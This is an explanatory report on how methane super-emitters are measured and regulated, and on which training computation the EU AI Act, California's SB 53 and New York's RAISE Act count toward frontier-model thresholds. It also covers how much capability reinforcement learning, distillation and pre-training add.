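If super-emitters release most of the methane, regulators can do a lot by finding a few hundred bad sources. Otherwise, companies have to deal with many thousands of modest leaks that satellites can't pick out. Two recent studies give very different estimates of super-emitters' share, though both define a super-emitter as a source releasing more than 100 kg an hour.

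For *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026), Carbon Mapper flew over the New Mexico side of the Permian for nearly three weeks in spring 2024. The survey covered wells, compressor stations, gas plants and pipelines that handled 98% of the area's production. The team detected 1,380 plumes from 529 sources, with average emissions over repeated flights equivalent to 0.65 million tonnes of methane a year. The aircraft couldn't measure smaller leaks, so the team used satellite data from TROPOMI to estimate the area's total emissions over the same weeks, equivalent to 1.28 million tonnes a year. The sources detected from the air therefore accounted for about 50% of the total, or between 37% and 73% after allowing for errors in both estimates.

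The much lower figure of 10–20% comes from the fixed sensors at 940 US production facilities. Project Canary, the monitoring company behind that study, used software to estimate each site's emissions every 15 minutes from methane concentrations and wind data, producing 24.7 million estimates. The company concludes that "Super emitters are not the key problem." However, about a tenth of the sites produced half the total emissions.

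Some of this difference comes from the equipment each team studied. The New Mexico survey included pipelines, compressor stations and gas plants, whereas the sensors were only at production facilities. Super-emitters could easily account for a large share of a whole basin's emissions but a smaller share of the emissions from its wells.

Sites with fixed sensors may also be unusual. Installing the sensors normally requires the operator's agreement, which probably favours cleaner sites, as it does with visiting crews. The New Mexico team, by contrast, flew over almost every site, including those whose owners would never have invited them. Continuous monitoring should also shorten large leaks, if someone responds to the alarms. Both effects would make even accurate sensor readings a poor guide to unmonitored sites.

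The instruments probably contribute too. Large plumes often rise, and a sensor near the ground may catch only their edge. The New Mexico paper cites a blind test in which continuous monitors on the ground severely underestimated releases the size of super-emitters. Aircraft can miss smaller leaks. In controlled tests Carbon Mapper's instrument detects most plumes above 10–45 kg an hour, but in New Mexico the limit was closer to 70–150. The study could therefore estimate the smaller leaks only by subtracting the emissions it detected from TROPOMI's total for the basin. If TROPOMI underestimated that total, the study's estimate of the super-emitters' share is too high.

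To see how large these effects could be, suppose a basin emits 100 tonnes an hour, half of it from super-emitters. Production sites account for 20 of the 50 tonnes from super-emitters and 40 of the 50 tonnes from smaller leaks, so the super-emitter share at those sites is 20 tonnes out of 60, or 33%. If the sensors register only half of the gas in large releases, the measured share falls to 10 tonnes out of 50, or 20%. A study of the whole basin could therefore report 50% and a study of its production sites 20%, even though the leaks were the same.

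Definitions also matter, but one difference between the studies' definitions should have narrowed the gap. The aerial team measured individual sources, while the sensor team estimated emissions for whole sites. Four leaks of 30 kg an hour at one facility put the site above 100 kg an hour, so measuring by site should have raised the super-emitter share in the sensor study.

An aerial survey can overestimate or underestimate emissions, depending on which rare releases are happening when the plane passes. In the part of New Mexico that Carbon Mapper surveyed most often, the first two complete scans gave totals 30–40% lower than the next two. Sensors that run all year avoid this problem. Most of the New Mexico releases lasted at least two hours, however, and 18 of the 369 events in that area continued throughout the campaign.

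The New Mexico design is better for estimating a whole basin's emissions because it covers nearly all the equipment and compares the result with an outside total. However, its estimate has a wide range and describes only one part of one basin over a few weeks. MethaneSAT's results suggest that small sources also matter. In parts of eight US basins that contain only production equipment, areas with less than 7% of the output accounted for 40% of the methane. Many of these areas have old wells that produce very little, so even a modest leak is large compared with the gas sold. Even the New Mexico study attributes about half the methane to sources below 100 kg an hour.

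### Places and times that satellites miss

All the satellites in the table depend on reflected sunlight, so they can't measure at night or through thick cloud. TROPOMI passes over daily, but sunlight, the ground surface and the weather affect whether it obtains usable data. *Global observational coverage of onshore oil and gas methane sources with TROPOMI* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2023) maps the number of days a year with usable data. Missing data can be mistaken for the absence of a leak.

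Methane is hard to measure by satellite over water because water reflects little infrared light. MethaneSAT's assessment has no figure for Qatar, which has the world's largest natural gas field, because most of Qatar's gas is offshore. The team was starting to collect more offshore data when it lost the satellite. Daylight measurements can also mislead if emissions vary with the time of day. If crews do most of their maintenance during the day, for example, an average of daytime passes will overstate the gas they vent. Some operators enclose their flares, which hides the flame from satellites that detect flaring by its heat and light.

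### How measurement entered the rules

The UN Environment Programme makes the most direct use of satellite data. Its Methane Alert and Response System looks for large plumes, identifies the likely facility, and alerts the government and the company. According to Earthworks, a US campaign group citing the IEA, recipients answered 12% of alerts in 2025, up from about 1% a year earlier. Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* reports response rates at or near 100% in Yemen, Argentina and Oman, and the head of the UN's methane observatory credits those responses with major emissions cuts. But recipients can answer an alert without repairing the leak, and the UN can't penalise those who ignore one.

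The UN programme also runs the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, a voluntary scheme whose 153 member companies account for 42% of global oil and gas production. Members report at five levels and promise to move up over time:

| Level | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A single methane figure for its operations in a country or joint venture |
| 2 | Totals for broad categories, such as flaring and venting |
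| 3 | Emissions by type of source, usually from generic emission factors |
| 4 | Emissions by type of source, from measurements or factors specific to its equipment |
| 5 | Level 4 figures, compared with measurements of whole sites |

Level 5 is the first level that would reliably expose the errors that undermine inventories. A company's source-by-source figures for a facility might add up to 20 kg an hour, while a drone circling the site measures 60. The company could report 20 at Level 4 without knowing anything was wrong, but Level 5 requires it to look for the other 40, which could be coming from a stuck valve or an open hatch. The comparison can still miss emissions, because companies usually measure only a sample of their sites and may visit on a day when emissions are low.

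The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports that companies with near-zero methane commitments now produce more than half the world's oil and gas, up from less than 20% in 2021. Under one of these commitments, the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, 56 companies aim to keep methane emissions to 0.2% of the gas they sell by 2030. MethaneSAT found no basin that met this level. Basins also contain companies that never signed, so this doesn't show that every signatory is missing its target.

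The EU has made a similar reporting system compulsory. Its Methane Regulation, which took effect in August 2024, requires oil and gas companies in the EU to quantify emissions source by source, then measure whole sites and explain any differences between the two results. Independent verifiers check the reports. The regulation also requires regular leak checks and restricts venting and routine flaring.

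The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so the harder part concerns imports. Under the 2024 text, importers have until January 2027 to show that gas, oil and coal under new contracts come from producers with equivalent monitoring. A producer in Texas would have to show how it measures its emissions even if US law doesn't require it to. From 2028, importers must report the methane intensity of production, and from 2030 that intensity must stay below a maximum that the European Commission is to set. As of late 2026, the monitoring duties inside the EU have begun, but the main requirements for foreign producers have yet to take effect.

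In the United States, the Biden administration added third-party measurements to two rules in 2024. Under one, the EPA certifies organisations that can detect releases of at least 100 kg an hour with aircraft or satellites. The EPA forwards their findings to the operator, which has to start an investigation within five days. The other rule changed the national reporting programme so that, from January 2025, companies had to report large abnormal releases above the same rate, including those found by third parties.

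A company that reports a release also has to estimate how long it lasted, which a single flight can't show. Suppose a plane detects a leak of 200 kg an hour at a site that crews inspect every three months. If the leak lasted two hours, it released 400 kg. If it began just after the previous inspection, 90 days earlier, it released 432,000 kg. *Estimating Methane Emission Durations Using Continuous Monitoring Systems* recommends fixed sensors partly because infrequent surveys are a weak way to establish when a release began. The sensors might underestimate a large plume's rate but still record its start and end quite well, so it makes sense to combine them with aircraft.

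The Trump administration has put much of this on hold. The IEA reports that US compliance deadlines for various methane requirements, including the third-party notification programme, have moved to January 2027. Congress postponed a fee on methane from large oil and gas facilities until 2034. In September 2025 the EPA also proposed suspending the oil and gas part of the reporting programme until 2034. The agency would then lose both the new reports of large releases and the operators' reports its inventory relies on for ordinary sources such as tanks, so compilers would have to estimate more of the total from older data.

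## Which computation the AI laws count

AI developers can measure their computation far more easily than inventory compilers can measure methane, so the total developers report depends mostly on which operations the law requires them to count.

The EU, California and New York have each enacted a definition of the computation that counts toward a model's training total. All three include reinforcement learning and leave out the computation a model uses to answer customers. They differ on whether to count other computation, such as that used to generate training data.

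### What each threshold triggers

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than its FLOP count suggests, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a model below it.

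The Act's preamble describes only briefly what to count. The Commission supplied the details in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials have so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

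California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of frontier models must publish a short report on each new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

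New York's governor signed the first version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. The amended definition uses California's wording, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The 10²⁶ figure had already appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report models above it to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it didn't specify which stages of work counted as training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

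The table shows whether each kind of computation counts towards the threshold. A reward model is a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning, usually when a computer can't check the answer directly.

| Computation | EU AI Act with the July 2025 guidelines (10²⁵) | California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (10²⁶) | Executive Order 14110, revoked (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
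| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under a general rule | Yes, by name | Not specified |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned | Not specified |
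| Failed experiments | No, if the only benefit is what staff learned | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Inference for users | No | No | No |
| Scaffolding | No | No | No |

### Reinforcement learning counts in all three places

California's law explicitly requires the total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that, under the same wording in New York's law, a model could finish pre-training below the threshold and cross it afterwards.

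The preamble to the EU AI Act covers computation on activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's April draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), also listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. The July annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, so someone comparing the two versions might conclude that the Commission dropped it.

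Reinforcement learning very likely counts. In July the Commission decided that a complete list of what to count wasn't feasible, so it wrote a general rule instead. Developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly contributes to updating its parameters, as reinforcement learning does. The annex also exempts the training of reward models, and that exemption would have little point if reinforcement learning itself didn't count.

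The Commission treats a company's later work on its own model as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after release. This closes most of the loophole that the phrase "prior to deployment" might leave for developers who release a model first and do the reinforcement learning later. Developers below the threshold are supposed to keep monitoring their total throughout the model's life. If a company released a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then used another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would pass the EU threshold and the company would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

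### Synthetic data and the samples nobody used

Developers often have a model write far more training text than they need, then keep the best of it. Under the EU guidelines, the computation used to generate all of that text counts if the data stay private. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The computation for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find those ten.

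The computation used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if anyone can access the data, since they may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this rule lets a developer subtract that computation from its total by publishing the data. But rivals would then get the data for free, which would probably deter developers in most cases.

The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is harder to apply. The Commission exempts computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and the exemption covers failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. The computation used to generate a batch therefore counts in full if the developer keeps a tenth of the batch, but may not count at all if the developer keeps none. Between those cases, a company has some freedom to decide where one experiment ended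 and the next began.

SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the computing power used to generate it counts. The law lists the original training run and later changes to a model, and generating text is neither. Often a different model generates the text. But the list begins with "shall include", so it may not be complete, and the basic definition covers computing power used to train the model. That arguably includes the computing power a developer uses to run a model for weeks solely to produce training material.

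The narrow reading could also treat almost identical computation differently depending on how the developer uses the results. Suppose a model attempts a million mathematics problems and the developer adjusts it according to its scores. Producing those attempts is an integral part of reinforcement learning, so it should count in California. If the developer instead saves the correct answers and fine-tunes the model on them, producing the same attempts looks more like generating synthetic data, and only the fine-tuning would clearly count. In the EU, producing the attempts would count in both cases as long as the data stayed private.

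### Teacher models, and a disagreement about what the guidelines mean

The July guidelines exclude the computation used to train a "parent" model for distillation, whether or not the developer treats parent and student as the same model. They also exclude the computation used to train auxiliary models such as reward models. They do count the computation used to run the parent when it generates private training data for the student, though this is much less than the computation used to train the parent.

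By contrast, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says that developers of distilled or quantised models should include the FLOP used to create the original. (Quantising a model means storing its parameters less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run.) This advice concerns a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

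The text the Commission approved in July contradicts this for distillation. It explicitly excludes parent models, and for models without systemic risk the guidelines define training compute even more narrowly, as only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates.

DLA Piper's claim about quantisation is better supported. A quantised model is built from the original's parameters, and the guidelines count earlier training when a developer merges existing parameters or starts from them. The teacher's training therefore counts towards a student model's total if the student starts from the teacher's parameters, but not if it only copies the teacher's answers.

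The firm's reading may have another explanation. The Commission interprets "model" broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. It might therefore treat a company's smaller, distilled version as the same model as its teacher. The distilled version would then share the teacher's legal status without adding the teacher's FLOP to its own count. The guidelines don't settle this. The same reasoning couldn't apply to a company that distils someone else's model, because the broad interpretation covers only work by the original developer or on its behalf.

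Some of the confusion also predates the final text. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and cites the Commission's April draft in support. That draft's passage on what to count included synthetic data generation but didn't mention distillation, so it could be read as including teacher models, but the July text can't be read that way.

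Counting every teacher model would count the same computation many times, because one teacher can train dozens of students and all of its computation would be added to each student's total. Also, a small company using another firm's model as a teacher usually doesn't know how much computation went into it.

New York briefly had a rule that avoided these problems for some distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the December 2025 version of the law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. The student was covered because of its connection to the teacher, so nobody had to add the teacher's operations to the student's. The March 2026 amendments narrowed the definition by removing this provision, but also widened it slightly by dropping the requirement that a frontier model cost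 more than $100 million in computation.

### After training ends

None of the laws counts scaffolding. Nor do they count inference for customers, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The Commission's April draft gave scaffolding as an example of what is not counted. The July text omits the example but leads to the same result, because the preamble limits the count to work before deployment and the general rule focuses on the capabilities of the model itself.

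The state laws also exclude companies that supply only the scaffolding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use other companies' models, or build applications on them, aren't frontier developers in New York. Both states require large frontier developers to send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But that duty begins only after a model has crossed the training threshold, and computation spent on internal use doesn't count toward that threshold.

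The EU count can include inference if the output later becomes training data. A developer might save its model's best answers to customers and train the next model on them. Those answers are private, model-generated text, which fits the guidelines' description of data whose generation counts, although the developer ran the model to serve customers. The guidelines don't address this case, and a developer could reasonably argue that it would have run the computation anyway.

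### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines let developers choose any sound method and describe two. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second (the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100), run for 88 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

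The other formula starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same total as for the chips in the previous example.

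The Commission recommends this approximation only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a small fraction of theirs for each token. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula gives an answer 20 times too high. The April draft dealt with this by defining P as the parameters active at each step. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research centre, also discuss the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures.

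The formula also needs adapting for reinforcement learning, because it omits the operations used to generate each attempt. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the model with 500 billion parameters generates 7.5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them once, the total is 8 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that applied 6 · P · D without adjustment would miss a quarter of the total, and a larger share if the model learned from only some of its attempts.

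The hardware formula can err in the opposite direction. To save memory, developers often have chips repeat some calculations instead of storing the results. The guidelines exclude these repeats, so an estimate based on chip activity may need a deduction.

### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer uses the two stages just described, with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training followed by 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Part of the pre-training data comes from a teacher model with a trillion parameters, which had earlier taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The teacher privately generated 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best tenth. Generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because generation needs only the two operations per parameter for each token.

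| Computation | FLOP used | EU count | California, excluding synthetic data | California, including synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
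| Threshold | | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

California's law covers the model only if the computation used to generate synthetic data counts. Including it raises the total from 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁶, to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above it. Counting reinforcement learning without synthetic data does not bring the total over the threshold.

The same choice makes no difference in the EU, where pre-training alone is six times the threshold. The EU's detailed rules matter for smaller models. If every number in the example were a tenth as large, the EU count would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, and leaving out the synthetic data would lower it to 9 × 10²⁴.

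Discarded samples account for most of that difference. If the developer of the smaller model had been allowed to count only the tenth of the synthetic data it kept, the model's total would have been 9.2 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not have applied.

The teacher is the largest item in the table, but none of the legal totals include it. New York's original rule could still have covered the full-sized student because its teacher used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule would have applied only if the teacher cost more than $100 million, the distillation cost more than $5 million, and the student was about as capable as the teacher. New York's amended law leaves the same uncertainty about synthetic data as California's.

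### The permitted error

A developer's estimate for the EU must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because developers must first estimate the total before the main training run begins, when they can't know exactly how the run will go. They must also document their assumptions.

A 30% margin is enough to put the smaller version of the invented model below the threshold. If its true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, a developer could report 8.5 × 10²⁴, because 30% above that figure is just over 1.1 × 10²⁵. Any model with a true total of up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ could fall below the threshold in the same way. The April draft accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%, which would have kept the smaller version above the threshold.

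The margin covers only honest uncertainty, so a developer that knows its total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ can't report less. It is also small compared with the tenfold errors possible in the simplest methane estimates. For models near a threshold, the choice of which computation to count can matter as much as the accuracy of the arithmetic. The California and New York definitions give no formula or margin.

### When two companies train the same model

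All the totals so far are for training by a single company, but developers often build on models that others have released. Suppose one company releases a model after training it with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an unrelated company then adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

In California, the combined total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ seems to make the result a frontier model, because the count includes the original run and later changes. It is less clear who the frontier developer is, because that definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶ by itself. Read literally, the law could apply to the model but to neither company. A court might instead attribute the original run to the company that built on it. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them, which suggests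 that its lawyers don't consider the question settled.

EU officials generally assign a developer's duties to a company that modifies someone else's model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10²⁵ is 3 × 10²⁵, so the second company would remain below the limit, while the first would already have duties for its own model. DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning that used far less than a third of the original compute materially change what a model can do, and thinks the Commission could still treat such a change as significant.

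Officials have ways to revise these definitions. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new Act. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law, which might let it settle how to treat synthetic data. A bill introduced there in July 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would make large developers hire outside verifiers to check whether they follow their own safety plans, but would not change the definition of a frontier model.

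## How much capability comes from training after pre-training

The EU rules and both state laws count an operation of reinforcement learning the same as an operation of pre-training. This would do little harm if the two improved a model by similar amounts, or if developers always divided their computation between them in the same proportions, but neither has been true since late 2024.

### Attempt, score, update

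Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks runs in rounds. The model usually attempts each task many times, and software scores every attempt, often as 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The training software then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the adjusted model starts on the next batch of tasks.

Suppose a model tries one problem 16 times and gets it right four times, for an average score of 0.25. A common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, compares each attempt with that average. A correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. Every token of a correct attempt becomes a little more likely, including any wrong turns on the way, because the score depends only on the final answer. Over thousands of problems, wrong turns appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so the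 model gradually makes fewer of them.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works only on a model that already gets some answers right, and pre-training largely determines which problems it can sometimes solve.

Generating the attempts usually takes most of the chips' time, but not always most of the operations. As in the earlier calculation, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains the model once on every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. It accounts for more than half if the developer discards more than two-thirds of the tokens, for example because many problems were too easy or too hard.

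Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so chips must produce them in order and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. During learning, they can process a whole finished attempt at once. Suppose generation takes 2 operations for every 6 in learning, and the chips reach 5% of their peak speed while generating and 40% while learning. Generation then takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time and learning takes 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so generation fills 73% of the time with 25% of the operations. A claim that reinforcement learning took "half the compute" could therefore mean quite different things depending on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP.

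### From 1% of training to a large share

Post-training took about 1% of the training compute for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, which was typical of the older practice. For R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

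That estimate comes from outside the company and is probably too high. DeepSeek's paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, gives about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The company had already reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore took about 4% as much chip time as pre-training, and probably an even smaller percentage in FLOP, since chips work less efficiently while generating text.

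In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart in which reinforcement learning was about as large as pre-training. The company didn't publish the numbers behind the chart, so outsiders can't check the comparison or tell exactly what it included.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers were increasing the computation used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training's computation would match it within about a year. Growth that fast can't continue for long afterwards, because a stage that already uses half the chips can grow only about as fast as the developer's chip supply.

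Leading developers have not published how training compute was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning for their 2026 models. The most useful recent figure is a total for both stages. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Reinforcement learning for those models must therefore also have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and if it used half the total, each stage took less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

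A share of around half is plausible for a heavily trained reasoning model in 2026, given xAI's chart and the growth since. But this is an extrapolation, and the share could easily be several times larger at one company than at another.

### What the extra training bought

Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 rounds of reinforcement learning updates. The comparison is fairly clean because DeepSeek used the same base model throughout. But the model also learned to write much longer answers, so part of the gain depended on using more computation for each answer.

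OpenAI's results look just as dramatic but are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 77%. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training for o1 used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

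The 10% figure and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o are both guesses. The scores are also for o1 at its "high" setting, where it generates long reasoning before answering, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra training from that of extra inference compute.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending the same computation on more pre-training. Scaling laws support this. If each tenfold increase in pre-training brings a similar improvement, a 10% increase brings only about a twenty-fourth as much. Even if the guess about o1 is too low by a factor of five, making the increase 50%, the improvement would be less than a fifth of that from a tenfold increase.

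The gains may also have been unusually large on these tests, because developers use similar mathematics and science questions with definite answers in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when reasoning models appeared, but not on an index based on WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems with only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on work under those conditions. It also notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning text and inference compute over the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

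### Why the returns should fall

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, argues that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to teach a model. The model receives a correction for every token it predicts in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass or fail.

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the result is predictable, and only about 0.08 bits on average for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Ord estimated in 2025 that training on such results gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from per hour than pre-training does. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because an agent that works on software for hours may get only one result at the end.

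Some bits are more useful than others, however. Many corrections in pre-training concern details such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while a passing grade on a difficult proof bears directly on what the developer wants the model to do. That could explain how R1-Zero improved so much from so little information. Long tasks are still a problem, though developers can reduce it by scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result.

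Ord's argument also fits with Epoch AI's evidence once the starting size of reinforcement learning comes into the calculation:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, the first takes very little compute and the third takes four and a half times as much as all the earlier training. Epoch AI's examples come from the top of the table, where reinforcement learning was small compared with pre-training, while Ord's concern is about the bottom, where it was larger. The high returns of 2024 and 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what another tenfold increase would achieve now, and a rule that permanently gave reinforcement learning a high weight would probably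 overcorrect.

### Capability from another model's training

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. For "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 3% and Melbourne 1%. These probabilities also show which mistakes are plausible, so the student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, which would supply only the word "Canberra".

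An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate a Google language model called BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% as much compute as BERT's. Together, the two training runs took 103% of BERT's training compute, plus the compute needed to run BERT while training DistilBERT. DistilBERT looks about 30 times as efficient as BERT only if its own run is counted alone. Its developers still saved compute, because Google had already trained BERT.

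Large developers now use distillation routinely, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the small and medium-sized versions of Llama 4 partly by distilling a much larger model, Behemoth.

Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student learns from text the other model wrote. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training it. The text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the estimate covers running GPT-4o but not training it. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case because few models of its time learned from so much synthetic text.

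Developers also use models to prepare the tasks for reinforcement learning. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models write practice environments, including tools, tasks and the standards for marking them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models, including what they called a "universal verifier", with helping their system win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

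These channels can spread an ability to many models with little compute, but somebody usually has to produce it first. They therefore make compute a worse guide to capability, especially for models just behind the leading ones. The developer of a leading model has no stronger model to copy, but it can still have its best model generate many answers and train the next one on the correct ones.

### The 2026 pre-training record

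On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released data that complicate the conclusion, easy to draw by late 2025, that pre-training had stopped mattering much. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In it, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pre-training produces.

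Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability the model assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test.

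OpenAI measured next-token prediction loss on its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. This means the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

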